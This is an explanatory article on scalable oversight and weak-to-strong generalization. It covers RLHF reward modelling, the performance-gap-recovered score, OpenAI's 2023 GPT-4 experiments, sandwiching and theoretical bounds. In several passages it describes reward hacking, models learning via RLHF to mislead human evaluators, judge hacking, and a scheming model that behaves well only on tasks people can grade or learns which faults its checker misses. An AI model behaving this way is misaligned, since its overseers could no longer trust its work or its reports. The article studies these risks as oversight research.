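# How weak-to-strong and scalable oversight methods are supposed to work

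## The problem of supervising a stronger model, and what a mechanism must specify

Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. It is needed because nearly every method of training a language model to behave in a certain way depends on an overseer, a person or another model whose judgment of the output supplies the training signal. These methods work well as long as the overseer can tell good output from bad. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the difficulty as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. An older definition, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces to Amodei and colleagues in 2016, focuses on how to align a model during training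 with only a limited amount of human oversight. The two problems often occur together, since work that is hard to judge also takes a long time to judge.

Researchers have proposed many methods, such as debate, amplification and weak-to-strong generalization. Some proposals give a procedure and a reason to expect it to work, while others mostly describe the desired result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the evidence for them comes almost entirely from experiments.

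### How judgments become a training signal

The standard way to turn a language model into an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, give the outline. Raters read several responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The developers then train the assistant, by trial and error, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In the usual version the reward model gives each response a number r, and training adjusts these numbers until the formula

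P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

fits the raters' choices as closely as possible. If raters pick A three times out of four, r(A) ends up about 1.1 above r(B). Whether A is in fact the better response appears nowhere in the equation.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the raters with a model, whose verdicts become the reward. In the best-known version, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges responses against written principles. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Constitutional AI showed that such principles can partly substitute for continuous human judgment. Burns and colleagues note that the method still begins with a phase of RLHF. AI feedback costs less than human feedback, but the judging model has to be able to distinguish good work from bad.

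An overseer who lacks that knowledge may give random verdicts, in which case r(A) and r(B) come out roughly equal and the assistant learns nothing about the difference. Systematic errors, which recur on a recognisable kind of input, do more harm. If raters consistently favour a confident tone, the reward model will score confident answers higher, and the assistant will learn to sound confident. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its reward by exploiting errors in how the overseer assigns it, without doing the task any better.

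*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) helps isolate the cause by comparing a model trained with an imperfect reward to one trained with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers to questions or for programs that passed every unit test. Under the perfect reward, correctness rose while human approval rose slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators marked themselves unsure. Under the imperfect reward, approval and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong work both rose much more, because the model had learned to persuade them. When the overseer is a model acting as judge, this behaviour is called judge hacking, and later experiments have measured it with and without debate.

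### A change too large to read

Burns and colleagues illustrate the problem with a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code followed the user's intentions, whether it was safe to run, or whether the assistant answered questions about it honestly. This was a thought experiment in 2023, but in May 2026 a change of that size went into Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude, working at once, translated Bun into another programming language, Rust, in 11 days. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.) The change added 1,009,272 lines, or about 92,000 a day, far more than anyone could read.

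Two more copies of Claude reviewed every line with instructions to find faults, and Sumner merged the change only after Bun's existing tests had passed on all six platforms. Nineteen known regressions, features that had worked before the change and no longer did, still got through. One came from a statement that looks almost the same in both languages. It ran in every version of the program in the old language, but the new language's compiler dropped it from the version that users receive.

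Suppose raters had to compare two such rewrites, only one of which has this fault, to train the next model. The two look alike and both pass the tests, so the raters would judge by what they can see, perhaps tidy formatting or a reassuring summary. The reward model would then learn to give higher scores for those features.

It is becoming common for code changes to go in without a person reading them closely. Claude writes about 90 percent of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) calls manual line-by-line review "incredibly difficult if not impossible" at the team's current pace, and the team has moved most of the reading to machines. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. That is a good result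 by the team's chosen measure, but the measure leaves out faults that nobody notices, which are the hard case for oversight.

### Two strategies, and how to combine them

One response is to improve the overseer's judgment. A model might point out flaws for a human rater, or help split a task into parts small enough to check. This is scalable oversight in the narrow sense. The other response, weak-to-strong generalization, accepts the flawed judgment and relies on the strong model to do better. A weak "teacher" supplies labels, some of them wrong, and a strong "student" trains on them. Suppose a reviewer gives the right verdict on 60 percent of code changes. Scalable oversight would give the reviewer tools that raise this accuracy to, say, 75 percent before training begins. Weak-to-strong generalization would train the strong model on the reviewer's unaided verdicts and hope that the model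 is right more often than the reviewer.

A weak teacher could plausibly supervise a stronger student. Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some internal grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the teacher only has to get the student to use knowledge it already has, which researchers call elicitation. But the student could instead copy the teacher's mistakes, and experiments are needed to find out which happens.

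Ansh's *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* treats the two strategies as a single research direction and sketches a procedure that combines them. A rater asks the model to criticise two of its own responses, then records which one they prefer and how confident they are. The developers train a reward model only on the comparisons the rater felt confident about. The critiques improve the labels, and the reward model has to generalize to the cases left out of its training data.

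*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* lists several other combinations, including one that divides tasks between the two methods. Developers would supervise directly wherever an assisted person can judge the work, and rely on generalization where evaluation is no easier than generation or where labels are scarce. The author warns that applying weak-to-strong training to tasks nobody can evaluate involves a "leap of faith", and that a superhuman model would probably understand when its developers were taking it. He would rather avoid the leap, and suggests using a weak-to-strong model as a cross-check on one trained by other means.

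### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues, who had small models supervise GPT-4, introduced the usual score for weak-to-strong generalization. It needs three accuracies from the same test: the teacher's, the student's, and a ceiling, which is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. The performance gap recovered is then

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

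If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 72 and the ceiling is 80, PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 12/20 = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as if every label had been correct. A student with a respectable PGR can still perform poorly, as this one does by getting 28 questions in 100 wrong.

PGR depends on ground truth, the correct answers that the experimenter knows and the overseer does not. The experimenter uses them to grade all three models and to train the ceiling. But a developer with enough correct labels could train the strong model on them directly, without the weak teacher. PGR therefore can't be measured on the problems that motivate the method. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that ground truth will be missing for superhuman tasks. They also checked their methods against it many times during development,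 though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks from these checks. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, concluded that even when a model generalizes as hoped, somebody has to verify this with a signal more reliable than naive human supervision.

The score also becomes unstable when the gap is small. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 80 percent is about 1.3 points. An error of that size in the student's accuracy shifts PGR by about 0.06 if the gap is 20 points, but by about 0.6 if the gap is 2 points, enough to make a failed method look successful. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), for example, Mistral-7B taught Llama3-8B to solve school mathematics problems. The teacher scored 11.6 percent and the ceiling was 12.6, so one point of accuracy spans the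 whole PGR scale. On a common-sense test, the same teacher scored 89.4 percent against a ceiling of 89.1, and the researchers treat PGR as invalid in such cases. EleutherAI set aside four of its 25 datasets because teacher, student and ceiling were all close to perfect.

Weakly supervised models can exceed the ceiling. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), reward models trained with one weak supervision method beat the reference trained on correct labels by an average of 0.11 points on test data from the same source as the training data.

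### Sandwiching

Sandwiching is a design for testing oversight with people. *Confirmation bias* (2025) credits the proposal to Cotra (2021), with a forerunner in Irving and Askell (2019). The experimenter picks a task that specialists can do but that neither non-experts nor the model can do reliably alone. The non-experts then work with the model, using the oversight procedure being tested and getting no help from the specialists. Their answers are compared with the specialists' answers. Bowman and colleagues ran a first trial on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on a time-limited version of QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant clearly outperformed both the assistant alone and their own unaided efforts. *Confirmation bias* notes that other studies of people working with AI have found benefits that depend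 heavily on the task.

According to the research talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, if a procedure lifts non-experts to the level of experts, that is evidence that experts could use it to get reliable work beyond their own level. This extrapolates from a measurable gap to a higher one that nobody can measure. The test also requires tasks on which specialists still outperform the model, and these become scarcer as models improve. Researchers often create the gap artificially instead, by asking a judge about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not read.

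Ansh would use sandwiching to compare both strategies on equal terms, but only on the assumption that the model is not scheming (deliberately working against its evaluators). A scheming model could recognise the kinds of task people can grade, behave well on those, and cause trouble elsewhere.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Many proposals for improving the overseer's judgment assume that checking work takes less effort than producing it. This assumption holds fairly well for the Bun rewrite. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to write the new version by hand, whereas checking it meant running about 60,000 existing tests that did not depend on the programming language. However, those tests did not catch the 19 regressions.

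No test suite can settle whether a project needs a feature, so a reviewer has to understand both the underlying problem and the code before deciding whether to accept a change. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) describes reviewing contributions to Apache DataFusion, an open-source database query engine. The number of proposed changes awaiting a decision rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and most of the new ones seemed to come from short prompts to AI agents. Lamb observes that creating such a proposal takes much less effort than reviewing it. Much of the AI-written code is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or treats a symptom rather than its cause. Lamb's complaint is more about the effort of reviewing than the ability to do it, but for an overseer with limited time, both problems have the same effect.

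When judging a response is easier than writing one, people can supervise models that write better than they do, but only up to a point. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* gives a rough estimate of that point from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. On InstructGPT's tasks, raters could still judge models trained with 100 to 1,000 times the pretraining compute of a model that matched their own writing, but beyond that range they would need help.

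A checker does not always have to be more capable than the model it checks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one model to flag another's wrong answers. On MMLU, a checker of the same size from a different model family did as well as a much stronger one. Stronger checkers did better on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, but the difference in capability had no clear effect on school mathematics.

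### Four questions for any proposal

A proposal can sound complete and still leave out what decides whether it works. Four questions bring out the gaps:

1. What exactly is the procedure?
2. What makes the result better than the overseer's unaided judgment?
3. Which condition must hold, and can anyone check it without ground truth?
4. What happens as the capability gap grows?

A mechanism must describe its procedure in enough detail for someone else to run it. The description should state who sees which material, who gives the verdict, and whether the verdict is used as a reward, a label or a decision to accept the work. It must also say specifically where the improvement comes from, such as extra information, a division of the task, or knowledge the student already has.

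A condition is more useful when someone can test whether it holds. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person checks a single model's answer over several rounds. The guarantee depends on limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Each application has to supply these limits, but both rates are ones that someone could try to estimate. A condition such as "the student has a good grasp of the task" is of little use until someone says how to test for it.

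The question about the gap matters because a method that works today may stop working with the next model. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) requires an oversight mechanism to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated success rates for four oversight games and found that the rates declined as the overseen system grew stronger.

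"The weak model will supervise the strong one" states an outcome but answers none of the four questions. A developer with a mechanism in mind would have to say more. For example, for each code change from the strong model, the weak model writes inputs meant to make the program fail, and a computer runs them. The strong model gets its reward only if the change survives them all. This improves on having the weak model read the code, because running a program exposes failures that the weak model would miss when reading. The scheme works only if every serious fault causes a failure on some input the weak model can produce. The developer can partly test this by planting known faults and counting how many the weak model finds, although the strong model's own faults may be harder to find. As the gap between the models grows, the strong model can learn which kinds of fault the weak model never triggers,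 and its reward will then rise while the number of serious faults stays the same.

The answer about the gap is discouraging, but experimenters can test it by looking for that divergence between reward and faults, whereas no experiment could provide evidence against the one-line version.

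## OpenAI's 2023 experiment: GPT-4 trained on labels from smaller models

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues introduced a repeatable procedure for having a weak model supervise a strong one. They worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company had formed earlier that year to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. No such systems existed to experiment on, so they used a small language model in place of the human overseer and a much larger one in place of the superhuman system.

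### Three training runs

Each experiment used fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a particular task. The researchers split the training data in half and fine-tuned the teacher on the correct answers to one half. The teacher then labelled the other half, and they fine-tuned the larger student on those labels. They also trained a second copy of the larger model on correct answers and used its performance as the ceiling for the student's.

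The smaller models shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The smallest teachers were pretrained with about a ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute, and the largest with about a tenth. The paper's "GPT-2-level" teacher is a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself.

The experiment used three kinds of task. For language classification, the researchers converted 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment into yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50 percent. For chess, the model had to produce the best next move in puzzles from the website Lichess. For reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot responses a human rater had preferred, using OpenAI's data from training ChatGPT. "Ground truth" in the reward modelling task means the rater's choice, even if the rater chose badly.

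### Results of plain fine-tuning

Students outperformed their teachers in nearly every pairing, but by very different amounts.

| Task family | PGR | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language classification | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers; often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers; can exceed 0.4 when the gap is small | PGR falls |
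| Reward modelling | About 0.1; almost never above 0.2 | PGR stays low |

Larger teachers raised PGR on both language and chess tasks. Summaries of the language result differ partly because the paper gives more than one figure. The introduction gives a typical PGR of about 0.5 when a GPT-2-level model teaches GPT-4, while the results section gives a median of about 0.25 for the smallest teacher and the largest student.

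Reward modelling had the worst results, and it matters most for oversight because RLHF depends on it. Reward model accuracies were between roughly 60 and 72 percent, so a PGR of 0.1 amounts to about one percentage point. Burns and colleagues concluded in the 2023 paper that RLHF without further work "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models", but changed "will likely" to "may" in the version they published at a conference in 2024.

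The chess results also show a weakness in PGR. GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, so these models could solve some puzzles before any fine-tuning. When the teacher was much weaker, fine-tuning on its labels sometimes made the student worse than it had been before. PGR can still be positive in these cases because it compares the student with its teacher.

### The confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning rewards the student for matching the teacher's mistakes as well as its correct answers. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer. For a question x, let f_w(x) be the teacher's probability that the answer is "yes", and f(x) the student's. Let f̂(x) be the student's probability rounded to 0 or 1. Training then minimises

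L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x)).

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the student's probability equals the target. The f_w term rewards agreement with the teacher, and the f̂ term rewards confidence in whichever answer the student already favours. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The student therefore starts by learning the task from the teacher and later relies more on its own answers.

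Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2. Under plain fine-tuning, the target is 0.7, so training pulls the student towards "yes". With α at 0.75, the two parts together act like a single target of 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, where the 0 is the student's 0.2 after rounding. This target is slightly below 0.2, so training pushes the student further towards "no".

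That is an improvement only if "no" is correct. The formula cannot distinguish a teacher's mistake from a student's, so the technique depends on the student being right more often than the teacher when they disagree. The rounding also uses outside information. The researchers set the cut-off so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which suits datasets they had balanced in advance. They considered this practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

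On the language tasks, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest teacher and the largest student. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was small, which would make sense if a small student's disagreements with its teacher are less reliable. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues describe the resulting model as performing between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and acknowledge that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data".

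EleutherAI used the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to teach the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Students beat their teachers on all 21 datasets that could show a difference. The confidence loss did better than plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21, but the advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 and 0.079 on two tests). This replication supports the basic effect with open models. It is weak evidence for or against the jump to 0.8, because at these sizes the original experiment had also found only a small benefit from the confidence loss.

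A simpler idea is to discard the labels the teacher is unsure about, much as Ansh's combined procedure would do with human raters. Burns and colleagues tried training only on the 5 to 20 percent of examples in each class where the teacher was most confident. This helped when about 60 percent of the labels were correct, but stopped helping once 70 to 80 percent were. Stronger regularization, rephrased inputs and several other standard remedies for noisy labels didn't consistently help either.

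### Intermediate models and extra text training

On chess, PGR fell as the gap between teacher and student widened, so the researchers tried several small steps instead of one large one. In this technique, called bootstrapping, a small model labels puzzles to train a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. The researchers used two intermediate sizes and 50,000 new puzzles at each step. With plain fine-tuning, accuracy levelled off as the students grew, but with bootstrapping it kept rising. In preliminary trials, bootstrapping produced only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. The researchers suspect this is because PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap widened, so smaller steps could do little to improve it.

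For reward modelling, OpenAI's researchers first tried to make the task more familiar to the student. They took the conversations from the comparison data, removed the raters' preferences, and trained the student to predict the text of every response, good or bad, before training it on the teacher's labels. This raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2, even when measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. However, some responses came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned more from them than a truly weak overseer could provide.

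### Do students copy their teachers' mistakes?

The student models copy some of their teachers' errors. On the reward modelling task, when the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall before it had seen all the training data once. It kept getting better at matching the teacher's labels, but by then it was learning the teacher's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 0.15 to performance gap recovered (PGR) compared with training to the end. Finding that moment requires ground truth, so Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" and do not count it as a method.

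The rate at which a student agrees with its teacher can also show that it copied the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the student gives the same answer on 80, the student must have repeated at least ten mistakes, because at most 70 of the shared answers can be right. Under plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mainly on questions the teacher had got wrong. Larger students also repeated fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, even though larger models have more capacity to fit those errors.

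How much a student improves depends heavily on which labels are wrong, not just how many. In one test, the researchers built teachers whose answers the student could reproduce exactly, and the student barely improved on them. They then took correct labels and flipped some at random until the error rate matched the teachers'. These errors followed no pattern the student could learn, and it scored far above the accuracy of its labels.

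In a more extreme test, the researchers added the teacher's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could now match its training labels by repeating the verdict. With plain fine-tuning, average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046.

Human overseers are likely to err systematically, judging easy cases well and hard ones badly. To study how models generalize from easy cases alone, Burns and colleagues trained them on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Large models trained on easy language examples often did well on the full test, so the chess result may not hold generally.

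### The elicitation hypothesis

Burns and colleagues argue that the gains come from eliciting what the strong model learned in pretraining. In their prompting experiments on seven language tasks, the largest models did about as well on many of the tasks with five correctly answered examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning on correct labels. This supports the claim that the knowledge was already there, because five examples are far too few to teach such a skill from scratch.

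Another experiment comes closer to showing that weak labels can bring this knowledge out. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to predict the correct answers. Its accuracy was 72 percent on the original model and 78 percent after the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels, so training on partly wrong labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82 percent.

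The gains in accuracy fit the hypothesis but do not establish it. The test with randomly flipped labels showed that a student can also beat its labels by averaging out errors it cannot predict. Later theoretical work formally describes when a student can do this. Larger students were less likely to copy mistakes, but this evidence is also ambiguous because they trained on limited data and might have learned the mistakes with more of it.

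Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested the hypothesis more directly, using 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the original language tasks. They sorted the test questions by whether the teacher and the ceiling model answered correctly. Where only the ceiling model was right, the student was right 71.9 percent of the time, which points to elicitation. Where only the teacher was right, the student was still right 42.2 percent of the time, so it apparently also learned things from the teacher that training on correct labels had not brought out. Some of this could be luck, because random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. Even so, the result suggests that elicitation is a large part, but not all, of the explanation.

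Pretraining does seem to be essential for language models to outperform their weaker teachers. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of two open model families, and found that students began to outperform their teachers only after a certain amount of pretraining.

### Two ways in which the experiment may be too easy

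Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment differs from supervising superhuman models in two ways, both of which could make their results look too good.

Future models may find human errors easier to imitate than GPT-4 found the errors of smaller models. GPT-4's pretraining did not specifically prepare it to predict the mistakes of small language models, whereas a model trained on vast amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a human rater would say. It could then score well in training by giving the answer the rater expects, even if it knows a better one. Almost all of the benefit vanished in the test that included the teacher's verdict in the question, which is an exaggerated version of this situation.

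The other is that the pretraining data already contained human-level work on many of the tasks. It very likely included, in some form, questions much like those in SciQ, a set of simple science questions. Nobody has written superhuman answers that a model could be trained on, so any superhuman knowledge would have to come from another source, such as reinforcement learning, and that knowledge may be harder to elicit.

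An experiment with images partly addresses this concern. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with an accuracy of 56.6 percent, labelled pictures for a model pretrained on unlabelled images. The student reached 64.2 percent against a ceiling of 74.9, a PGR of about 0.42. The method can therefore work when the pretraining data contain no examples of the task's answers. But people recognise everyday objects easily, so the experiment doesn't involve knowledge beyond human level.

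*Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a forum post from November 2025, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same explanation. If weak labels steer a model towards the best behaviour in its pretraining data, the method can be expected to reach roughly top human performance at most. The post also says that one of the paper's authors had not been pursuing the method because it sometimes fails.

### How the experiment answers the four questions

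The paper fully specifies the procedure, OpenAI released code, and other groups have repeated the experiment on open models. But outsiders cannot check the GPT-4 results, because the models and the ChatGPT preference data are private and the paper's figures identify the language datasets only by number.

The explanation for why the student outperforms its teacher is still a hypothesis. Elicitation has good support on the language tasks, but it does not by itself explain the poor results on reward modelling. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may not represent that task clearly, which fits the gain from extra text training. They still list the difference between the language tasks and reward modelling as an open question.

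The method works only if the student already has a good grasp of the task and the teacher's errors are hard for the student to learn. A developer who does not know the correct answers can measure how often the student agrees with the teacher, but cannot tell from this whether the student is copying mistakes or correct judgments. Burns and colleagues propose checking whether a model's answers are consistent across different prompts. They leave open whether anyone can reliably estimate the student's error rate without correct labels.

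As the capability gap grows, the trend is different in each of the three task families, so there is no general trend to extrapolate. The researchers' wider plan for alignment assumes that the method might only need to bridge a gap of about four orders of magnitude in effective compute, enough to align a first model that could take over alignment research. It also assumes that the resulting reward model will stay reliable when another model trains against it, or that little such training will be necessary. The researchers tested reward models only on fixed pairs of responses and never used one to train an assistant, so they did not test whether an assistant would learn to exploit the remaining errors.

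## Why a student can outperform the teacher it imitates

Suppose two teachers label the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 70 percent right. The questions fall into ten groups of 100, and all the questions in a group have the same correct answer. The erratic teacher makes 30 mistakes in every group, scattered at random. The systematic teacher makes no mistakes in seven groups and gets every question wrong in the other three. A student trained on one teacher's labels can't tell the questions within a group apart, so it gives the whole group a single answer. It matches the labels best by choosing the teacher's more common answer in that group.

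The erratic teacher's more common label is correct in all ten groups, so its student scores 100 percent. The systematic teacher's student repeats the teacher's mistakes in three groups and scores 70 percent. The teachers are equally accurate, so the difference comes from whether the student can reproduce their mistakes, as in Burns and colleagues' test with randomly flipped labels.

A large language model can tell almost any two questions apart, so something else has to stop it from learning the teacher's mistakes. Since 2024, theorists have studied several possible explanations, using models simple enough for proofs.

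### Similar examples

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) starts from the observation that a good model usually gives similar inputs the same answer. Two inputs are neighbours if they are similar in some chosen sense, for example if one paraphrases the other. A teacher might mislabel one film review but label most of its neighbours correctly. A student that treats neighbours alike can copy that mistake only by getting the neighbours wrong too, so copying it makes the student match the teacher's labels less well overall.

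The theorem covers inputs that share one true answer. Let α be the teacher's error rate on them, which must be below one half, and d the rate at which student and teacher disagree. Let r be the share of inputs that have at least one neighbour to which the student gives a different answer. The last quantity, c, measures how closely the teacher's correct labels surround its mistakes. Take any large enough set of correctly labelled inputs that the student could get right, and suppose it makes up half of all the correctly labelled ones. Its neighbours must then include more than c times half of the mislabelled inputs. If d and r are not too large,

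student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c) + 2αr / (1 − 2α).

With c and r at 0, the bound is d + α, which holds for any student because a student can be wrong only where the teacher is wrong or where the two disagree. A larger c lowers the bound. Under the erratic teacher, every group mixes right and wrong labels, so c is about 1. With d at 0.3, the bound is 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.15. The student's actual error is 0, so the bound is loose, but it still guarantees that the student improves on the teacher. Under the systematic teacher, no correctly labelled question has a mislabelled neighbour, so c is 0. With d also at 0, the bound is 0.3, which is exactly the student's error.

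Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if it appeared less often. If the counts were equal, the rule gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text model.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
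| Teacher's error | 11% | 33% |
| Bound on the student's error (tighter version) | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error, worst of five runs | 4% | 35% |

The student made fewer errors than its teacher on negative reviews and slightly more on positive ones, and the bound distinguished the two cases. The student also classified reviews that the rule had left unlabelled, with error rates of 16 percent on negative reviews and 29 percent on positive ones.

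A student that only counts words would have gained nothing from the same labels. It could reproduce the teacher's rule exactly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", which would leave it no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word. Whether a student outperforms its teacher therefore depends as much on the student's representation as on the teacher's mistakes.

### The misfit inequality

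Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked at the range of functions a student can produce. Their student keeps its pretrained representation fixed and trains only a final layer to minimise squared error. Averaging over all inputs, they proved that

mean (student − truth)² ≤ mean (teacher − truth)² − mean (student − teacher)².

The last term is the misfit, which is how much the student still disagrees with the labels it trained on. The student improves on the teacher by at least this amount.

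The proof represents each function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the mean squared difference between their functions. The functions the student can produce form a region V, which contains the true function but may not contain the teacher. Training moves the student to the point in V closest to the teacher.

The student, teacher and truth form a triangle. If the angle at the student were less than 90 degrees, a small step from the student towards the truth would land closer to the teacher. That step would stay inside V as long as V is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. But the student is already the point in V closest to the teacher, so the angle must be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

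The two-teacher example matches this account if the student can give each group any number from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). Under the erratic teacher, the best fit for a "yes" group is 0.7. The teacher's squared error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.21. The student's squared error is 0.3² = 0.09, which equals the teacher's error minus the misfit. Under the systematic teacher, the student fits every label, so the misfit is 0 and the student does not improve on the teacher.

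A lower squared error does not always mean more correct answers. Suppose the correct answer to every question in a group is "yes", and the teacher gets only 40 percent of them right. The student learns to predict 0.4 for each question, which lowers the squared error from 0.60 to 0.36, consistent with the inequality. But 0.4 rounds to "no", so the student's accuracy on that group is zero, compared with the teacher's 40 percent.

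The inequality also assumes that the truth lies in V. If the closest function in V misses the truth by a squared error of ε, the guarantee weakens by a term that grows with √ε, and training on a finite sample weakens it further. Charikar and colleagues showed that this assumption matters by swapping the models' roles, so that the model with the better representation taught the other. The student then did worse than its teacher, by an amount that matched the misfit.

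They also used the inequality to choose among eight students, each with a different weak teacher, that predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat. They picked the student with the smallest difference between its teacher's error and the misfit, and it was the best of the eight. However, its error was 1.07, above the exact inequality's limit of 0.90. The other seven also exceeded their limits, so the assumptions held only roughly. Using this rule also requires correct labels to measure the teacher's error.

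Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The misfit becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another that depends on their order:

cross-entropy(truth, student) ≤ cross-entropy(truth, teacher) − KL(student, teacher).

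The guarantee holds for a student that minimises KL(student, teacher), whereas ordinary training minimises KL(teacher, student). Mulgund and Pabbaraju also average k final layers to make the set of possible students nearly convex. The guarantee then has an error term that shrinks as k grows. In their experiments, the gain closely followed the misfit with k at about 100. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) removes the convexity assumption. But the guarantee for averaged layers and reversed KL does not automatically cover a GPT-4 fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

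### Stopping before the student learns the mistakes

A student that could represent all of its teacher's mistakes can still outperform the teacher if it learns the truth faster than the mistakes. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses two-layer networks with a fixed, random first layer, where more neurons make a stronger model. The student has infinitely many neurons. The teacher has a limited number but is otherwise trained perfectly, so all its error comes from its size.

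The student's function is a sum of patterns, from smooth to intricate, and the student learns the smooth ones faster. After training for a time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of each pattern in the teacher's output, where ψ is larger for smoother patterns. If ψ is 1 for the pattern that contains the truth and 0.01 for one that contains the teacher's errors, then at t = 5 the student has learned 99 percent of the truth and 5 percent of the errors. If training never stops, the student learns the errors in full too and matches the teacher.

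The gain has a limit. On a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1,

student's error ≥ (teacher's error)².

A teacher with an error of 0.1 can therefore produce a student with an error of 0.01 at best. Medvedev and colleagues had already proved a limit of this kind in 2025. Oliveira and Paquette show that a well-chosen stopping time reaches the limit, up to a constant factor, when the truth consists of patterns of a single complexity. Their result relies on an approximation that closely matches simulations, but they have not proved it for these networks. If the truth mixes smooth and intricate patterns, there may be no single stopping time that suits them all.

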